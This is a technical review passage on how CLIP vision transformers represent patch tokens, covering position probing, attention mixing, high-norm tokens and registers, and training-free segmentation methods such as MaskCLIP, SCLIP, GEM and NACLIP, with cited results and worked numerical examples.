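A trained network can extract more detail from the deep tokens than the patch-text readout does. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) compares ordinary CLIP with language models that take in images through all 576 patch tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, and concludes that the patch tokens contain detailed image information. The paper also tests new layers trained on top of a frozen CLIP model to use these tokens. The version that added position codes to the tokens had the highest average accuracy.

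Position codes would help little if the content were scattered randomly across the grid, so this is a hint that content and place are still linked. But the new layers can combine information from all 576 tokens, so their success doesn't show that any one token represents its own patch.

### Can a token's grid position be decoded?

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict a token's grid coordinates in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels or captions. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the early layers and fell to about 20 per cent in the deepest ones, which is still above chance (about 7 per cent for one of 14 rows and 0.5 per cent for one of 196 cells). DINOv2 kept its position information through more of the middle layers than the supervised model did.

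The paper also splits each token at position p in image x into three parts:

$$f_p(x)=\mu+\mu_p+c_p(x)$$

Here μ is the average over all positions and images, μ_p is the amount by which the average token at position p differs from μ, and c_p(x) is what remains for image x. Probes given only c_p(x) did no better than chance. The position information available to a linear probe therefore lies in μ_p, which doesn't depend on what the image shows. A token could lose all the content of its patch and still carry this vector.

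A second study shows that a successful position probe is easy to misread. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the tokens of coloured squares to distinguish three horizontal positions. One of the encoders was the SigLIP model in Gemma 3, a close relative of CLIP trained with a different loss. Before the first attention layer, the probe was 100 per cent accurate on new colour arrangements. It also assigned a probability of 0.90 to the square's position when applied to background tokens in the same column, compared with 0.20 for background tokens elsewhere.

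No attention layer had yet moved content between patches, so the probe can't have relied on information about the square in those background tokens. It had learned to recognise the position embedding. Qwen2-VL's encoder has no position embedding at the input and uses position only inside attention. In that encoder, the probe started at chance, and the position information appeared over the first five layers.

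CLIP adds position embeddings at the input, as Gemma's encoder does, so a probe should find position easily in CLIP's early layers too. These two studies don't establish how much position information remains in CLIP's last layers.

### What happens when the pixels change?

Raghu and colleagues measured how much very small changes to each input pixel affect a token. They calculated the gradient of the token at the centre of the grid with respect to every pixel and averaged the result over 32 images. In the vision transformers, much of the image affected the token by about halfway through the network, but the token's own patch kept a particularly strong influence.

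Most of that influence reached the token through the residual stream. When Raghu and colleagues repeated the calculation on the outputs of the later attention layers, before the network added them to the tokens, the central patch no longer dominated. They also compared the size of each token's existing state with that of each layer's update in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. In the second half of the network, the patch tokens' existing states were large relative to the updates, while the class token changed much more. Attention in these classifiers could therefore gather information from the whole image without overwriting what each patch token already contained.

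Gradients describe the effect of only tiny changes, and replacing a whole patch could have a different effect. Ghiasi and colleagues report a test of larger changes in an appendix. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most and counted a patch as active if the feature exceeded 0.5 there. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and ran the network again each time.

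If activity depends on a patch's own pixels, blacking out 30 per cent of the active patches should leave about 70 per cent of the activity. Ghiasi and colleagues found this linear decline in every layer except the last. However, they measured the number or total strength of active patches, not their locations, so a feature could switch off in one visible patch and on in a blacked-out one without changing the count. Large black areas are also unusual in ordinary photographs, so they may affect the tokens in ways that a more natural replacement would not.

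Neither paper reports a pixel-change experiment on CLIP's patch tokens, and the CLIP studies by Zhou and Liu and their colleagues measure similarity and naming instead. A direct test would replace the patch on a flamingo's neck with one from another photograph, measure how much each of the 196 tokens changes at every layer, and then do the same for a neighbouring patch. If replacing the neighbouring patch changed the neck token more than replacing its own patch did, the token would depend more on the neighbour's pixels than on its own, even if it still matched the other flamingo tokens and had the right name.

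## How does attention mix the patch tokens?

The attention weights determine how much information each patch token takes from the others. In CLIP's deeper layers, patches all over the image put much of their attention weight on the same few tokens. If the patches on a dog instead attended mainly to one another, the mixing would do little harm and might make the dog easier to identify.

### Similar weights give similar updates

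In one attention head, let a_pj be the weight that token p gives to token j, and let v_j be the value vector of token j. The updates for two tokens p and q then differ by

$$o_p-o_q=\sum_j\,(a_{pj}-a_{qj})\,v_j$$

Attention computes the updates for any two patch tokens from the same value vectors, so the updates can differ only if the attention weights differ. Two patches with nearly the same weights get nearly the same update, however different they look.

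Take an image with two patches of dog and one of grass. Each value vector has two numbers, the evidence for "dog" and the evidence for "grass", and both dog patches attend mostly to the grass (all the numbers are invented):

| Patch | Value vector (dog, grass) | Weights on head, body, grass | Update (dog, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (4, 0) | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | (1.1, 2.9) |
| Dog's body | (3, 1) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | (1.0, 3.0) |
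| Grass | (0, 4) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (0.7, 3.3) |

The evidence for "dog" in the head's update is 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.1. A readout that picks the larger number would label all three updates "grass", even though both dog patches started with more evidence for "dog".

The block then adds each update to the token's earlier state. If the head token's earlier state was (1, 0), it becomes (2.1, 2.9), and its "grass" component is still larger. If it was (3, 0), it becomes (4.1, 2.9), and its "dog" component is larger. The damage therefore depends on the size of the update relative to the token's earlier state.

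In this example, the dog patches get the wrong label, but the map for "dog" is not inverted, because the updates contain more evidence for "dog" on the dog (1.1 and 1.0) than on the grass (0.7). Shared attention flattens such a map. To invert it, the grass patch would have to put more weight on the dog patches than the dog patches themselves do. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the update for the grass patch would be (2.8, 1.2). The grass would then be labelled "dog" and the dog "grass", much like the flamingo and the water in the example from Wang and colleagues. An inverted map can also arise without this difference in weights, as in the strip of three patches with α = −1.

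### "Global" patches crowd out related ones

*Explore the Potential of CLIP for Training-Free Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Shao, Tian et al., 2024) plots the attention weights between all 196 patches in CLIP's ViT-B/16. The plots for layers 9 and 11 have bright stripes, which mark a few patches that receive high weights from almost every patch. The paper calls these "global" patches. The class token also attends mainly to them, and hardly at all to the patches that show the object.

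The softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so a few high-scoring patches can reduce the exchange between related patches. Suppose a dog patch's attention scores are 2 for each of 30 dog patches and 0 for the other 166 patches. The dog patches together get 57 per cent of its attention. If six of the other patches now score 6 instead of 0, those six get 86 per cent, and the dog patches' share falls to 8 per cent even though their scores are unchanged. Each dog patch still gets about seven times the weight of an ordinary background patch, but the dog patches together have little influence on the update.

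Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might produce global patches. The first is that much of an image is irrelevant to its caption, so a few patches that summarise the image could act as a filter. The second is that these patches would leave the class token with fewer patches to attend to. Images with large areas of sky or sea tended to have more global patches, which fits the first reason. But the stripes only show that other tokens draw on these patches. Finding out whether the patches have also gathered information from the whole image requires looking at their content.

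The pattern is common from layer 6 to layer 11 and weakens somewhat in the last layer, which Shao and colleagues find strange. They propose that the class token, which training aligns with text, passes some meaning back to the patches there. They did not test this, and the design of the last block makes it doubtful. Patch tokens in that block can attend only to the class token's state from before the block, and the training loss doesn't depend on the patches' output from it. Another possible explanation, also untested, is that training adjusts the last block's query matrix only through the class token's query, so nothing trains the patches to attend to global patches there.

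The segmentation method CLIPtrase replaces the attention weights in the last layer with cosine similarities between pairs of queries, pairs of keys, and pairs of values. This raised the average mIoU over four benchmarks from 14.5 to 36.9 per cent. Grouping the patches into regions raised it to 38.0, and discarding the groups that global patches formed raised it to 38.5. The large first gain shows that the last layer's weights matter a great deal, but not how much of the harm comes from global patches, because the method replaces every weight at once.

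The full method works much worse in earlier layers. When Shao and colleagues applied it in layer 11 instead of layer 12, the average was 17.1, and in layer 9 it was 4.1. Later layers evidently rely on the original attention pattern, so the stripes are not simply a fault that one can overwrite in any layer.

### What high-norm tokens contain

The norm of a token is the length of its vector. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens in many vision transformers have norms roughly ten times those of the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37 per cent of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. The norms of these high-norm tokens diverged from the rest at around layer 15 of 40. The tokens tended to lie in uniform areas of background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

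Darcet and colleagues also found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, and *DINOv3* (2025) lists OpenAI's CLIP among the affected models. Zhou and colleagues report that these tokens emerge in CLIP's middle layers and stay at the same positions in later layers, and that only a few of the numbers in each token are very large.

To find out what these tokens contain in DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a token's grid position and to reconstruct the pixels of its patch. They also trained classifiers to predict the image's class from one randomly chosen token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these tests on several models, including the base-size OpenCLIP, in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026). They counted the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms as high-norm.

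| Test | DINOv2, normal tokens | DINOv2, high-norm tokens | OpenCLIP, normal tokens | OpenCLIP, high-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | 3.87 | 6.38 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.4 | 25.2 | 573 | 984 |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 59.2 | 69.5 |

The DINOv2 figures come from Darcet and colleagues and the OpenCLIP figures from Baxevanakis and colleagues. The two papers use different scales for pixel error, so the errors can be compared only between normal and high-norm tokens of the same model.

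In both models, high-norm tokens were worse than normal tokens for reconstructing their own patch and better for classifying the whole image. The gap in classification was much larger on some other datasets. Classifying aircraft types was 17.1 per cent accurate with DINOv2's normal tokens and 79.1 per cent accurate with its high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information about the whole image, and discards most of their local content.

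OpenCLIP's position results are less clear. A probe predicted the exact position slightly more often from high-norm tokens than from normal ones, but its average error was larger with high-norm tokens. This could happen if high-norm tokens are more common at certain positions, because a probe could then be right fairly often by guessing those positions. Darcet and colleagues found that DINOv2's high-norm tokens do cluster near the edges, and that at some positions more than 20 per cent of tokens had a high norm.

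The normal OpenCLIP tokens matter more for spatial correspondence because they make up 98 per cent of the grid. A linear probe found the exact position of only 6.8 per cent of them. That is well above chance (0.5 per cent), but the probe's predictions were off by 3.9 patches on average, compared with 5.4 for always predicting the centre. In the same study, the probe found the exact position of 45.5 per cent of DINOv2's normal tokens, on a finer grid. So the normal tokens in this OpenCLIP model have also lost most of their linearly decodable position information, though they may still contain the content of their patches.

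High norms and high attention don't always occur together. Darcet and colleagues treated them as one phenomenon, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found tokens in a smaller DINOv2 model that received a lot of attention without having unusually large norms. The stripes that Shao and colleagues saw are therefore not enough to identify high-norm tokens.

### How a few neurons create high-norm tokens

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the origin of high-norm tokens in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. They measured the largest patch norm after every attention layer and every MLP, averaged over 1,000 images. This norm jumped after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token's attention became concentrated on a few patches only after that. Fewer than ten of this MLP's 3,072 neurons were consistently very active at all the affected positions, wherever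 those positions were in the grid.

Darcet and colleagues had already shown how to keep high norms out of the patch tokens. They trained new models with a few extra input tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. Jiang and colleagues got a similar effect in finished models without any training:

1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch token with a norm above 75.
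2. For each MLP neuron up to layer 5, average its activity over the marked positions, and keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.
3. Add one token to the input, made up entirely of zeros.
4. Whenever the model processes an image, find the highest activity of each of the ten neurons at any position, copy it to the added token, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The added token then had the high norm and drew the attention, the patches no longer contained outliers, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3 per cent. The same procedure with randomly chosen neurons did not move the high norms, even when those neurons were given equally high activity. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the ten neurons without adding a token, accuracy fell by about 20 per cent, so the model needs a high-norm token, but it need not be an image patch.

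Jiang and colleagues could also move the high norms onto chosen patches to test directly what happens to the local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone writes the name of a different object on it. On about 1,000 such images, the writing caused OpenAI's CLIP to misclassify the object 50.5 per cent of the time. When they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the image (7.6 per cent). The affected tokens may therefore have kept some trace of the writing, but it had little influence on the final image vector.

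### Does removing high-norm tokens improve localisation?

Jiang and colleagues compared OpenCLIP before and after the change on several localisation tests:

| Test | Original | With added token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the object from the class token's attention (mIoU, %) | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Labelling ADE20K with a trained linear layer (mIoU, %) | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Finding objects in VOC 2007 with LOST (% correct) | 30.8 | 30.9 |

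Only the first test improved noticeably, although its share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 per cent. It measures where the class token attends, and high-norm tokens in the background disturb that attention. The other two tests depend on the patches. The ADE20K test trains one linear layer to label the patch tokens. LOST, an algorithm that needs no labels, finds an object by comparing the queries, keys or values of different patches. Adding the token raised DINOv2's LOST score from 32.2 to 53.8, but it made almost no difference to OpenCLIP's patches.

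Training with registers from the start did not help OpenCLIP's patch tokens either. When Darcet and colleagues trained their own OpenCLIP models, adding registers changed the ADE20K score from 26.6 to 26.7 per cent and lowered the LOST score on VOC 2007 from 38.8 to 37.1.

The ordinary tokens must contain a good deal of information about the categories at their locations, because a single linear layer scored 40.2 on ADE20K with the high-norm tokens still in place, and such a layer can only use what is already in the tokens. This score is not comparable with the 3.1 per cent that Wang and colleagues got from CLIP's patch-text readout, since it comes from a different model and a readout trained on labelled regions.

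Darcet and colleagues offer a possible reason why OpenCLIP gains so little. In their example image, the high-norm tokens stood out in maps made from the queries and keys but not in maps made from the values. They suggest that the value projection removes whatever makes these tokens unusual. If so, the tokens may contribute little to other tokens through attention. The block normalises each token before computing its value vector, so a few huge numbers in a token make all its other numbers small. If the value matrix then gives no weight to the huge numbers, the value vector will be short.

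In the dog example, this would replace the value vector of the grass, (0, 4), with (0, 0). The two dog patches would still give the grass 70 per cent of their attention, but their updates would be (1.1, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.2), and both would indicate "dog". Attention to such a token reduces the exchange of information between related patches but does not add content from elsewhere. The evidence that this happens in OpenCLIP is only visual, and a proper test would measure the lengths of the value vectors. A bright stripe in an attention plot is not proof of contamination, because an update depends on the values as well as the weights.

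### Do high-norm tokens explain the whole failure?

High-norm tokens are too few to explain CLIP's poor maps directly. They make up two per cent of the 196 patches, or about four, so even if all four had the wrong label, the other 192 could still be right.

They are also unlikely to invert a map on their own, even though they lie mostly in the background and might match the object's name well because they contain information about the whole image. Suppose the object's patches have an average similarity of 0.21 to its name and 150 background patches average 0.20. Four of those background patches could lift the background's average above 0.21 only if each had a similarity of more than 0.57. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.01, each would need a similarity of more than 2, and a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

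So if high-norm tokens cause the failure, they must do so by affecting the other tokens. Schaffer and colleagues compared DINOv2 models with and without trained registers, which is relevant here. As before, A is the share of images in which the object's patches match the correct class better than the background does.

| DINOv2 model | A without registers (%) | A with registers (%) |
|---|---|---|
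| Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |

The giant model without registers has many high-norm tokens, but its maps are still right in three quarters of the images, so high-norm tokens are not enough to invert a model's maps. Registers raised A in three of the models and lowered it in the large one. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that registers do not determine whether a model's maps are right.

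The data do not fully support that conclusion for CLIP. None of the DINOv2 models counts as inverted (defined as A below 33.3 per cent), and Schaffer and colleagues tested no CLIP model with registers. High-norm tokens may still contribute to inversion under CLIP's training. One could check this by moving them into an added token, as Jiang and colleagues did, and measuring A again. SC-CLIP, a segmentation method, replaces such tokens in CLIP, while DeCLIP fine-tunes the encoder.

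Schaffer and colleagues ruled out a simpler effect of norms. A classifier's score depends on a token's length as well as its direction, so length could have caused the inverted maps they found in four of the ImageNet classifiers they tested. But all four maps were still inverted when they scored the tokens by cosine similarity, which ignores length. The patch-text readout for CLIP already uses cosine similarity, so a token's length cannot affect its score there. High-norm tokens may still have changed the direction of the others in earlier layers.

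The milder mixing in ordinary tokens hurts segmentation when the patches are unrelated but helps when they are related. Shao and colleagues tried several attention patterns in the last layer and averaged the mIoU over the same four benchmarks. The average was 28.9 per cent when each patch attended only to itself and 36.9 when it attended to similar patches. Both are higher than the average for the original attention, for which the paper gives two different figures, 14.5 and 21.8.

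The last variant used the true outlines to restrict each patch's attention to its own region, which keeps out any global patch in another region. The average rose only from 36.9 to 37.7, and ADE20K was still at 16.5. Better attention weights in the last layer could therefore no longer remove most of the remaining errors, which must come from the tokens that enter that layer or from the way the readout matches tokens to text.

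## Why does changing the last layer's attention improve localisation?

Several methods make CLIP much better at segmentation without any training, by replacing the attention weights in its last block. With the weights a_pj and value vectors v_j from the previous section, and W_o as the layer's output matrix, one attention head's update to patch p is

$$u_p=\Big(\sum_j a_{pj}\,v_j\Big)W_o$$

The methods keep the trained value and output matrices and compute only the attention weights a_pj differently. They concentrate on the last block because no later layer depends on its patch outputs.

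### Keeping only a patch's own value vector

The simplest replacement sets a patch's weight on itself to 1 and all its other weights to 0, which leaves

$$u_p=v_pW_o$$

Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, introduced this method as MaskCLIP. Their reasoning starts from CLIP's ResNets, where one attention layer at the end produces the image vector. The layer has a single query q̄, computed from the average over all positions. With F as the linear map that follows the attention and C as a constant, the image vector is

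$$F\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\bar q k_i^{\top}/C\big)\,v_i\Big)=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\bar q k_i^{\top}/C\big)\,F(v_i)$$

The two sides are equal because F is linear. Training aligns the left side with text, and the right side is a weighted average of one vector F(v_i) per position. Zhou, Loy and Dai infer that each F(v_i) already describes what is at position i in terms that match text. They also point out that training uses only the query q̄ in this layer, so queries from individual positions are not trained to find anything useful. In a vision transformer, the class token's query takes the place of q̄.

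The segmentation results support the inference, though the equation alone doesn't prove it, since an average can match a caption even if its parts are in the wrong places. In the paper's own tests with ViT-B/16, MaskCLIP raised mIoU from 4.3 to 12.5 per cent on COCO-Stuff and from 9.0 to 21.7 on Pascal Context. Wang and colleagues, who prepared the images differently, found a rise from 5.7 to 16.7 on COCO-Stuff and from 14.1 to 30.3 on average over eight benchmarks. The value vectors evidently hold much information about their regions that the original readout doesn't capture. But the change in attention may not account for all of the gain, because MaskCLIP also leaves out the last block's MLP.

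A patch that keeps only its own value vector gets no help from its surroundings. If a pink patch on a flamingo's wing has an ambiguous value vector, the clearer patches on the bird's neck can't correct it. Zhou, Loy and Dai therefore added a step called key smoothing. It replaces the class scores s_p of each patch with a sum over all patches, weighted by how similar their keys are:

$$\tilde s_p=\sum_j \cos(k_p,k_j)\,s_j$$

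Mixing the finished scores in this way raised the result on COCO-Stuff from 12.5 to 13.8 and on Pascal Context from 21.7 to 23.9. It can also spread an error, and in one of the paper's photographs it labelled every pixel "horse". Later methods use the same kind of comparison inside the attention layer to mix value vectors instead of finished scores.

### Why comparing a projection with itself finds related patches

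Let x_p be the normalised token that enters the attention layer at patch p, and let z_p = x_pW be its projection by some matrix W. If the attention scores compare projections made with the same matrix, the score of patch p with patch j is

$$z_p\cdot z_j=\|z_p\|\,\|z_j\|\cos\theta_{pj}$$

where θ_pj is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine of a vector with itself is 1, the highest possible value. If all the projections have the same length, no patch can therefore score higher than the patch itself, and the others rank by how closely their directions agree with it.

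Ordinary attention compares x_pW_q with x_jW_k. Because W_q and W_k are different matrices, a token can attend strongly to one quite unlike it. Suppose the token for a dog is (1, 0) and the token for grass is (0, 1). If W_q leaves a vector unchanged and W_k swaps its two numbers, the dog scores 0 with itself and 1 with the grass. Attention of this kind can be useful for collecting context, but it doesn't group similar patches.

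The three patches from the earlier dog example show the effect of self-correlation attention. Their value vectors were (4, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the original weights gave all three an update that favoured "grass". Comparing values with values, and dividing the scores by √2 before the softmax, gives:

| Patch | Scores with head, body, grass | Weights on head, body, grass | Update (dog, grass) |
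|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 16, 12, 0 | 0.94, 0.06, 0.00 | (3.9, 0.1) |
| Dog's body | 12, 10, 4 | 0.80, 0.20, 0.00 | (3.8, 0.2) |
| Grass | 0, 4, 16 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | (0.0, 4.0) |

Every update now favours the right label, but the body patch gives more weight to the head patch than to itself, because the head patch's vector is longer. Hajimiri and colleagues raise this objection to Wang and colleagues, who attribute the benefit of self-correlation to the high weight each patch gives itself. That explanation assumes vectors of equal length, but Wang and colleagues' method does not equalise the lengths. A patch with a very long key vector could still draw attention from patches across the whole image.

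### Comparing values along a second path

CLIP Surgery, a method by Li and colleagues, uses value-value attention:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Li and colleagues argue that the query and key matrices connect patches with different meanings because CLIP's training provides no signal about which patches belong together.

They wanted to use the new attention in several layers, but changing one layer alters the input to the next, which expects the original tokens. CLIP Surgery therefore runs the original network unchanged and builds a second set of tokens beside it. If x_i is the original token entering block i and f_i is the value-value attention of that block, including its output matrix, the second path is

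$$\hat x_{i+1}=\begin{cases}x_i+f_i(x_i)& i=d\\ \hat x_i+f_i(x_i)& i>d\end{cases}$$

with d = 7. Every f_i takes its input from the original path, so the changes add up without disturbing one another. The second path has no MLPs. At the end, the method compares its tokens with text.

Li and colleagues tested the parts with ViT-B/16 on Pascal Context, using their measure of contrast, which is negative when maps are inverted:

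| Version | Contrast |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | −16.7 |
| Value-value attention in the last layer only | 29.1 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, single path | −7.7 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, second path with MLPs | 32.3 |
| Value-value attention in several layers, second path without MLPs | 34.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from the last layer. Some of it may come from subtracting what the maps for different names have in common, because 34.3 is also the paper's result for the full method, which includes this step. Without the subtraction, the new architecture reached 31.2.

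When Schaffer and colleagues matched the tokens entering the last block directly to text, the maps were inverted in 98 per cent of images. The same tokens apparently give maps that are right on average if they first pass through the last block's value and output matrices and mix only with similar tokens. This makes sense because training adjusted these two matrices to turn the patch tokens into content that matches text once it is in the class token. Direct matching applies the final projection without that step, so it omits part of the processing that patch content normally undergoes before it is compared with text.

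Li and colleagues also measured how much of the best-matching token's attention falls on the named object, and the share was much larger with value-value attention than with the original attention. The comparison is unfair to the original attention if that token is taken from CLIP's own inverted map, because the token would then usually lie in the background, where attention to the background is appropriate.

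The segmentation scores are better evidence that mixing similar patches helps. In Li and colleagues' tests, CLIP Surgery scored 29.3 on Pascal Context and 21.9 on COCO-Stuff, while their reproduction of MaskCLIP scored 22.4 and 15.3.

### Almost any projection will do

SCLIP, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes only the last layer. It compares queries with queries and keys with keys, and adds the two sets of weights:

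$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QQ^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)+\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{KK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

SCLIP adds two softmaxes together. Each gives weights that add up to 1, so the weights for a patch add up to 2. SCLIP raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 14.1 for plain CLIP to 38.2, and the COCO-Stuff score from 5.7 to 22.4. MaskCLIP scored 30.3 and 16.7 on the same two measures.

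Wang and colleagues then replaced the query and key matrices with other projections. They tried the identity projection, which compares the tokens as they are, and random matrices, which are unrelated to CLIP's training. They also trained a new matrix on 64 labelled images from each dataset.

| Projection | VOC21 | Context59 | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys (SCLIP) | 59.1 | 34.2 | 22.4 |
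| Queries only | 58.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Keys only | 58.4 | 33.1 | 21.8 |
| Identity | 57.5 | 33.0 | 21.5 |
| One random matrix | 57.1 | 32.4 | 20.6 |
| Sixteen random matrices | 58.1 | 32.7 | 21.2 |
| Learned | 60.4 | 34.7 | 22.6 |

A single random matrix achieves 95 per cent of SCLIP's gain over plain CLIP on VOC21 and 89 per cent on COCO-Stuff. This is less mysterious than it looks, because random projections roughly preserve similarities. If W has m columns and its entries are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², then

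$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_pW)\cdot(x_jW)\big]=m\sigma^2\,x_p\cdot x_j$$

On average, then, a random matrix gives the same scores as the identity projection, up to a constant factor.

So the gain hardly depends on what CLIP's query and key matrices have learned. The information about which patches belong together is already in the tokens that enter the last block, which agrees with the similarity measurements by Zhou, Jiang and Zhu. Comparing queries with queries or keys with keys works well, while comparing queries with keys gives 18.8 on VOC21, so the harm comes from that pairing. But neither this test nor the similarity measurements can establish whether a token describes its own pixels.

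Wang and colleagues also tried sharpening the original attention instead of replacing it. They divided the scores by a smaller number, so that each patch concentrates on its highest-scoring tokens. Dividing by 2 instead of 8 raised VOC21 from 18.8 to 21.7 but lowered COCO-Stuff from 5.7 to 4.1. When each patch attended only to its single highest-scoring token, VOC21 fell to 14.8. The highest-scoring token is evidently often the wrong one, so overly wide attention can't be the only problem.

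Restricting each patch's attention to a window of three by three patches worked much better, scoring 42.9 on VOC21 and 16.0 on COCO-Stuff, close to MaskCLIP's 43.4 and 16.7. Larger windows did worse, and a width of seven gave only 28.1 and 8.0. Excluding distant patches therefore brings a large gain by itself, but reaching SCLIP's 59.1 and 22.4 requires a way to find which distant patches are related.

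### Repeating and combining the comparisons

The Grounding Everything Module (GEM) combines query-query, key-key and value-value attention. Bousselham, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Everything*, use a second path like CLIP Surgery's but first scale every projected vector to length 1:

$$p_i^{0}=\frac{x_iW}{\|x_iW\|}$$

This removes the advantage of long vectors, so each patch now really does score highest with itself. It also confines the scores to between −1 and 1. With no further scaling, the largest weight could be at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest, which is close to a flat average when there are 196 patches. GEM therefore divides the scores by a temperature τ, which it calculates from the average length of the tokens in the image:

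$$\tau=\frac{N\sqrt d}{\sum_i\|x_i\|}$$

Here N is the number of tokens and d is their dimension. Next, GEM replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors similar to it, and scales the result to length 1 again:

$$p^{1}=\mathrm{normalise}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p^{0}(p^{0})^{\top}}{\tau}\right)p^{0}\right)$$

It uses these updated vectors to calculate the weights for the values and averages the results for the three projections:

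$$O_W=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p^{1}(p^{1})^{\top}}{\tau}\right)V,\qquad O=\frac{O_{qq}+O_{kk}+O_{vv}}{3}$$

(The GEM paper prints a 2 in the last denominator, but *VideoGEM* (2025), which applies the method to video, describes this step as an average.)

Bousselham and colleagues interpret the procedure as clustering. Each averaging step pulls a vector towards the others in its group. In a simulation with 20 random vectors, more steps or a higher temperature produced fewer and larger clusters. The segmentation results fit this explanation fairly well. Segmentation was best with two extra steps on VOC, which averages 1.5 classes per image, and with one on Pascal Context, which averages 4.8, though the differences were about a point.

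Their other argument is weaker. They find that the trained projections are contractions, which bring any two tokens closer together, and suggest that this helps group the tokens of one object. But a contraction also brings tokens of different objects closer together. Besides, multiplying a projection matrix by 10 would stop it from being a contraction without changing GEM's output, because GEM scales all the projected vectors to length 1.

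With ViT-B/16, plain CLIP scored 10.4 on VOC in their tests. Value-value, key-key and query-query attention scored 41.9 to 43.9 without the scaling and temperature, and 44.4 to 44.8 with them. Averaging the three projections gave 45.1, and the full method reached 46.2. As in the tests by Wang and colleagues, which projection is used matters much less than comparing a projection with itself.

### Favouring the neighbours

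None of these comparisons takes distance into account, so a similar patch in the opposite corner counts as much as one next door. Neighbour-Aware CLIP (NACLIP), by Hajimiri and colleagues, adds a bonus for nearby patches to the key-key scores:

$$a_{pj}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{k_p\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|r_p-r_j\|^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}\right)\right)$$

Here r_p is the patch's position on the grid and σ is 5 patches. The bonus is 1 for the patch itself, 0.61 for a patch five patches away and almost 0 for a distant one. These bonuses multiply the patches' attention weights by 2.7, 1.8 and about 1, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

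Hajimiri and colleagues motivate the bonus with examples where SCLIP gives adjacent patches of the same object very different attention patterns. In one photograph, SCLIP fails to assign a cat's eyes to the cat because they look so unlike its fur, whereas NACLIP labels them correctly. This improvement comes from assuming that neighbouring patches usually show the same thing, which would help even if the eye tokens contained no information about the cat.

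They tested the two parts of the formula separately, without changing anything else in the last block:

| Attention in the last block | Average mIoU over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original query-key | 13.6 |
| Position bonus only | 25.9 |
| Key-key only | 25.4 |
| Key-key with position bonus | 27.9 |

The result in the second row is surprising because these weights are nearly uniform and don't depend on the image. On a 14 by 14 grid, a patch near the centre gives itself 0.8 per cent of its attention, whereas a plain average over all patches would give it 0.5 per cent. Such a broad average adds nearly the same vector to neighbouring tokens and provides little information about where things are. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from removing the original weights, so that they no longer obscure the differences already present in the residual stream.

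The full NACLIP reaches 39.4, but it also removes the last block's residual connection and MLP.

### The same replacement, with very different gains

Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, published another comparison of these attention patterns in July 2026. Along with the earlier papers, it gives four measurements of key-key attention with ViT-B/16 on VOC with a background class:

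| Source | Original attention | Key-key attention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 18.8 | 58.4 | 39.6 |
| Bousselham and colleagues | 10.4 | 43.9 | 33.5 |
| Hajimiri and colleagues | 18.6 | 36.0 | 17.4 |
| Zohra and colleagues | 13.4 | 21.3 | 8.0 |

Key-key attention helps in every case, but the gain varies by a factor of five. Part of the variation comes from how each paper prepares images and decides which pixels are background. Bousselham et al. also use a second path without MLPs, while Hajimiri et al. and Zohra et al. keep the last block's MLP and residual connection. The difference between the first and third rows is harder to explain, because both papers use the same image size, window and step, and neither comments on it. The gain in any one paper is therefore a poor measure of how much of CLIP's failure is due to attention.

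### Setting weak weights to zero

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every patch takes at least a little from every other. Zohra and colleagues replaced it with a function called α-entmax, which turns scores z_j into weights

$$a_j=\big[(\alpha-1)z_j-t\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

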